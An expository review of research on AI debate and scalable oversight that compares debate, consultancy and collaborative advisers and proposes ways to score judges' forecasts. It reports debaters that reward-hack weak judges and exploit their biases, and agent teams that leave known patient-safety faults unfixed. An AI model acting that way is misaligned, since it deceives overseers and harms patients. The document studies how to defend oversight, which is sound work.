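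If debate helps on some questions and harms on others, a developer could save computation by having agents vote first and debate only where it is likely to help. But those questions are hard to identify in advance. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* tried to do so from three initial votes, and identified questions where debate was safe but not those where it was useful. A split vote shows that the agents disagree, but not whether any of them has an argument that could settle the question.

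## What the measures show about debate as a means of oversight

In an oversight debate, the receiver is the judge, who may be a person or a model weaker than the debaters. The debate succeeds if the judge learns something true from the transcript, even if the debaters learn nothing from each other. It fails if the judge becomes more confident in something false. Choi and colleagues' result that talking leaves agents' average belief unchanged doesn't apply to the judge, because the debaters can know things the judge doesn't.

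When Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, they expected lying to be harder than refuting a lie. Later experiments mostly compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise the early results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Michael and colleagues (2023) gave debaters a text that the judges couldn't see, and debate beat consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate also helped weaker model judges in this setting. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) then tested judges who had the same information as the debaters, and debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some of the earlier gains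 may have come from debaters quoting the hidden text.

### Scoring the judge's forecast

The drop in log loss that measures the value of a single message can also measure what a judge learns from a whole transcript:

gain = log₂ (p_after / p_before)

Here p_before and p_after are the probabilities that the judge gives to the right answer before and after reading it.

Suppose a judge starts every debate at 50% for each side and ends at 80% for the side it favours, which is right in 70% of debates. When the judge is right, it gains log₂(0.8/0.5), or 0.68 bits. When it is wrong, its probability for the right answer falls from 50% to 20%, and it loses 1.32 bits. The average gain is 0.7 × 0.68 − 0.3 × 1.32, or 0.08 bits. The table shows what happens if the judge makes the same choices with more or less confidence.

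| Judge's final confidence | Rise in accuracy | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 points | 0.09 bits |
| 70% | 20 points | 0.12 bits |
| 80% | 20 points | 0.08 bits |
| 90% | 20 points | −0.10 bits |

The gain is largest when the judge's confidence matches its accuracy. A judge that ends at 90% confidence would have made better forecasts by staying at 50%, although it picks the right side more often than before. Such overconfidence matters to anyone who plans to act only on confident verdicts.

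If judges do better after a debate, comparison groups are needed to tell whether the debating caused the gain. One group should answer again without help, to show how much judges improve just by thinking again. Another should hear a single adviser, an arrangement called consultancy. A third should spend the same time reading other useful material, such as two advisers' separate arguments, because a debate usually gives the judge more to read than a consultancy does.

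### What one adviser does to a judge

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recorded human judges' answers and confidence before and after each session. The 68 judges assessed claims about COVID-19 in 448 debates and 448 consultancies, with GPT-4o as debater and adviser. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

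Judges' confidence was less reliable. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so their confidence ratings after consultancy were a worse guide than saying 50% every time. If they had given the same answers with a constant confidence equal to their accuracy, they would have scored 0.21 and 0.24. The scale may explain part of this, since some judges rated their initial confidence in their chosen answer below 40 out of 100, when the more likely of two options must have a probability of at least 50%.

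Consultancy looks weak here partly because the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer about half the time. In Rahman and colleagues' figures, judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser was right and fell from 61% to 37% when it was wrong. If judges responded the same way to an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time, they would be more accurate with consultancy than with debate.

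Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, explain why a high score of that kind would be misleading. A judge that simply believes a mostly honest model will be accurate, but it has no protection if the model starts to lie. They propose measuring how much better an agent does by telling the truth:

agent score difference = log p(truth) − log p(lie)

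The first term uses the probability the judge gives the true answer after an agent argues for it. The second uses the probability the judge gives the false answer after an agent argues for that instead. If these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the terms differ by 0.42 bits. If the judge believes whatever an agent argues, the two probabilities are equal, so the difference is zero and the agent has no reason to be honest.

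In a small test with 100 school mathematics questions and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, debate had the best agent score difference, and consultancy did worse than the judge working alone. Stronger consultants may make this problem worse, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites an earlier evaluation in which judges agreed with them more often and became less accurate as a result.

### People and models as judges

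Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct a judge's existing beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three short rounds, without knowing what the judge believed. Each human judge chose one statement from a pair and rated their confidence. They then read one debate or took part in one consultancy, and chose and rated again.

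| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41.3%, then 57.6% | 51.3%, then 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence rating | 58.2, then 67.9 | 57.4, then 73.4 |

Consultancy changed many people's minds, but about as often from right to wrong as from wrong to right, and it raised their confidence more than debate did. Debate mostly corrected errors. Final accuracy alone would have hidden much of this difference, because the gap between 57.6% and 48.8% could be due to chance in groups of this size.

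The debate group also started below 50%, so its gain may overstate what debate usually does. Two other groups in the study read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Across all three groups, which included 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, as 58 answers changed from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong. This gain is smaller than the debate group's alone, but the evidence for it is much stronger.

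The confidence of people who had read debates also carried some information about whether they were right. In a pooled sample, 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more were right, compared with 61% overall. The scale runs from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so an analyst can't convert the ratings into bits without guessing what probability each one stands for.

Carro and colleagues describe the results for model judges as mixed, which is more accurate than their title. The next table covers models that had no instructions about what to believe. It also shows the change in the number of errors, because most of the models already answered most of the questions correctly.

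| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (all 324) | 48.5% | 58.6% | −20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | −37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | −43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | +6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | +11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | +43% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | +90% |

Among the models, only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Debate removed a larger share of GPT-5.2's errors than of people's errors. The clear failure was Gemma, a very small model that ended at about chance.

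The researchers also told models to hold a true or false general belief about each topic, such as the false belief that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Among judges with false beliefs, accuracy after debate fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told judges both to answer from their assigned perspective and to revise it for good reasons. A judge that ignored a sound argument may have been following the first instruction.

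### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues gave judges problems they could check. One model, the proposer, attempted a programming problem or an abstract visual puzzle and argued for its answer. An equally strong critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. Neither debater had to defend a position it thought was false. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer argued for its own answer without a critic.

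The judges' scores are macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for finding correct answers and another for finding wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The last column below shows how often judges did their own checking in the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debate's gain over consultancy | Judge did its own check, consultancy and debate |
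|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The first gain falls to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, which is still significant. In the three successful pairs, debate lowered judges' rate of approving wrong answers by 7 to 10 points. That is the more valuable kind of improvement if the verdicts are used as training rewards, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

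Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge treats the critic's objection as a claim to check. Both conditions held in all three successful pairs. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges largely summarised what it said. Because the two conditions were always present or absent together, these five pairs can't show whether either would be enough alone.

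The critic's opening statement accounted for nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. On code, adding a second independent consultant instead of a critic made no significant difference for the stronger Qwen pair and lowered the weaker pair's score by 5.6 points.

### Whether the two studies conflict

The papers' titles suggest different answers to whether debate helps weaker models, mostly because the papers made different comparisons. Carro and colleagues mainly compared judges with their own earlier answers, while Elasky and colleagues compared debate with consultancy. Carro and colleagues tested only one model judge, Claude Sonnet 4, with both procedures. Without instilled beliefs, it finished at 79.0% after debate and 76.6% after consultancy, which isn't a significant difference. The lack of a clear benefit for this one judge is consistent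 with Elasky and colleagues' results, in which two of five pairs were unsuccessful.

The tasks also differed in what a judge could check. A judge can trace a program with an input that the critic says will break it, but has to rely on memory or on how plausible each side sounds to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Models that already remembered the answer had little to learn, whereas people often lacked facts that the debater defending the truth could supply. People still had to decide which debater to believe, and their modest final accuracy suggests that this was difficult.

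General capability doesn't explain the results well. Carro and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to the debaters to benefit. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are also closely related models, but alone they solved 28.8% and 60.5% of the puzzles, and debate helped. Whether debate helps probably depends on the gap in ability on the particular task. Testing the same judges on both kinds of question, and recording their probabilities before and after the debate, would settle more than another comparison of final accuracy.

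### Persuasion under pressure

A judge's belief can also move for reasons unrelated to evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. They changed how one side presented its case, sometimes the side accusing the culprit and sometimes the side accusing an innocent suspect. Verdicts moved an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side, whether or not it was right, so the opponent's replies didn't cancel the effect. The researchers had kept only alterations that swayed at least one model judge, so 8.6 points isn't an estimate for ordinary debates.

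Training could teach debaters to exploit such weaknesses, since they earn rewards for convincing the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems with a weaker, fixed model as the judge. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less correlated with the truth. With a critic, that correlation stayed stable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers.

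The critic needed a word limit because the judge favoured length. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem. A judge that learns from debaters today may therefore learn much less after they have trained against it, so its forecasts need to be scored again at intervals during training.

### Advisers that settle the question themselves

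In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the advisers try to agree, rather than having the judge choose between two arguments. Each adviser identified the point where their arguments differed, reconsidered, and then kept its answer or adopted the other's. The test used 620 expert-level questions on which two models had disagreed and one was right.

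| Procedure | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate between fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two separate advisers | 57.0% |
| Advisers try to agree | 62.1% |

The judge alone is a poor baseline because it had to choose from all the options. A judge that has seen two answers, one of them correct, would score 50% by guessing between them. On average, these judges did no better than that after fixed-position debates. They did better with separate advisers, which are the fairest comparison in terms of reading material.

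The collaborative score is also weak evidence of the judge's ability. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, adopted the advisers' shared answer in 605 of the 607 cases where they agreed. Before any discussion, the stronger adviser in each pair was right 64.6% of the time on average, so always trusting that adviser would have scored slightly higher. Nearly all the errors came from what Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps, in which the adviser with the right answer gave it up. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the advisers are generally honest. The procedure may work well for getting answers from cooperative models, but a judge that accepts any consensus provides almost no oversight.

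### Questioning a single model

Often a person has to decide whether to trust an answer from only one model. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) borrows a method from theoretical computer science in which a weak verifier tests a powerful prover. The person can ask for clarification at any time, but only passed checks count as evidence. Each check must have a known chance of catching a false claim, whatever the model says. The person rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it once enough have passed.

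Suppose a check catches a false claim at least half the time, as a standard randomised test does for a wrong matrix multiplication. If the person carries out every check correctly, a false claim will pass five independent checks at most 1/32 of the time, or about 3%. But more checks also give the person more chances to make a mistake. If they wrongly reject a true claim in 2% of checks, it will pass all five about 90% of the time (0.98⁵).

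This protects the person from a persuasive explanation, but it needs checks that are likely to find a fault. If a conference schedule has 1,000 requirements and a single conflict, checking one requirement at random has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. Zhang and colleagues proved their error limits but tested the approach only with models in the person's role. Answers that the verifying model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others.

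### Agents that check one another

A developer might hope that agents will oversee each other by reviewing work and discussing problems. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of the same Claude model. In one task, a manager and eight coders built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of $1,000 or less per patient. It couldn't meet both targets, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

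Software built by teams caught a smaller share of cases than software built by a single agent. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 with Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. In another task, which was to build a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An overseer therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from a test of one agent, or from the same team's record on other work.

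Code review didn't reliably close the gap, whether the coders reviewed each other's work or separate reviewers or the manager reviewed it. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system didn't help either. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two newest models, but not reliably on the recommender task. The most reliable change was to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to edit any file, and have the manager write a safety specification. Having a lead without the specification worked well for some models and unevenly for others.

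To find out why, the researchers had a model read each sepsis run and record whether any agent tested the complete system, discovered harm to patients, and tried to fix it. They then estimated how much of each improvement over the ordinary team remained after accounting for these three behaviours. All figures are in percentage points of sepsis cases caught.

| Arrangement | Improvement over the ordinary team | After accounting for testing and discovery | After also accounting for fixes |
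|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 16.8 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 18.2 | 6.4 |
| Specification | 15.2 | 15.4 | 14.4 |
| Specification and lead | 31.8 | 24.2 | 12.0 |

For the single agent, testing and discovery account for about 7 points and attempted fixes for another 13, so finding the harm was only part of the problem. Team members also tended to leave a known fault alone if it was outside their assigned part. Chu and Shen measured the same gap between receiving information and using it. The specification seems instead to have made the agents more cautious from the start.

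This analysis can't prove causation. The model that labelled the runs had access to each run's outcome, which may have made it more likely to find neglect in the bad ones, although it had to quote evidence. The three behaviours also explained much less of the gap in the recommender task. The direct comparison between arrangements gives stronger evidence that providing agents with a channel for raising concerns doesn't ensure that anyone will act on them.

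### Reading agents' conversations as an overseer

A person who reads a team's messages to decide whether its work is safe is in the judge's position, usually without an opponent to point out what the messages omit. Accuracy is a particularly poor measure of how well they judge, because most of the work may be fine. Suppose 10% of a team's projects contain a serious fault. An overseer who approves everything is right 90% of the time. If they forecast a 10% risk for each project, their average log loss is 0.47 bits. If a reassuring discussion leads them to forecast 1% each time, reading it has left them worse informed. They approve the same projects and are still right 90% of the time, but their average log loss rises to 0.68 bits.

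An organisation can test whether reading agents' conversations helps its overseers by including some projects with known faults. Some overseers forecast the risk from the finished work, read the conversation and forecast again. Others do the same but spend the time running tests on the work instead of reading. If testing improves forecasts more than reading does, reading the conversation is a poor use of overseers' time, even if it contains useful facts.

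When the conversation contains an objection, Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that the overseer should check it directly instead of waiting for the agents to resolve it. A reply such as "reviewed, looks good" deserves little weight unless the log also records which test the agent ran on the complete system and the result. If no agent had both the job of running that test and the authority to fix any problems it revealed, the absence of complaints is weak evidence that the work is safe.

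When several people read the same debate, they should record their forecasts before discussing it. In Carro and colleagues' study, people who had read the same debate were almost as accurate after discussing it (62.2%) as before (63.0%). Requiring panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered the accuracy of their group decisions from 49.0% to 44.0%.
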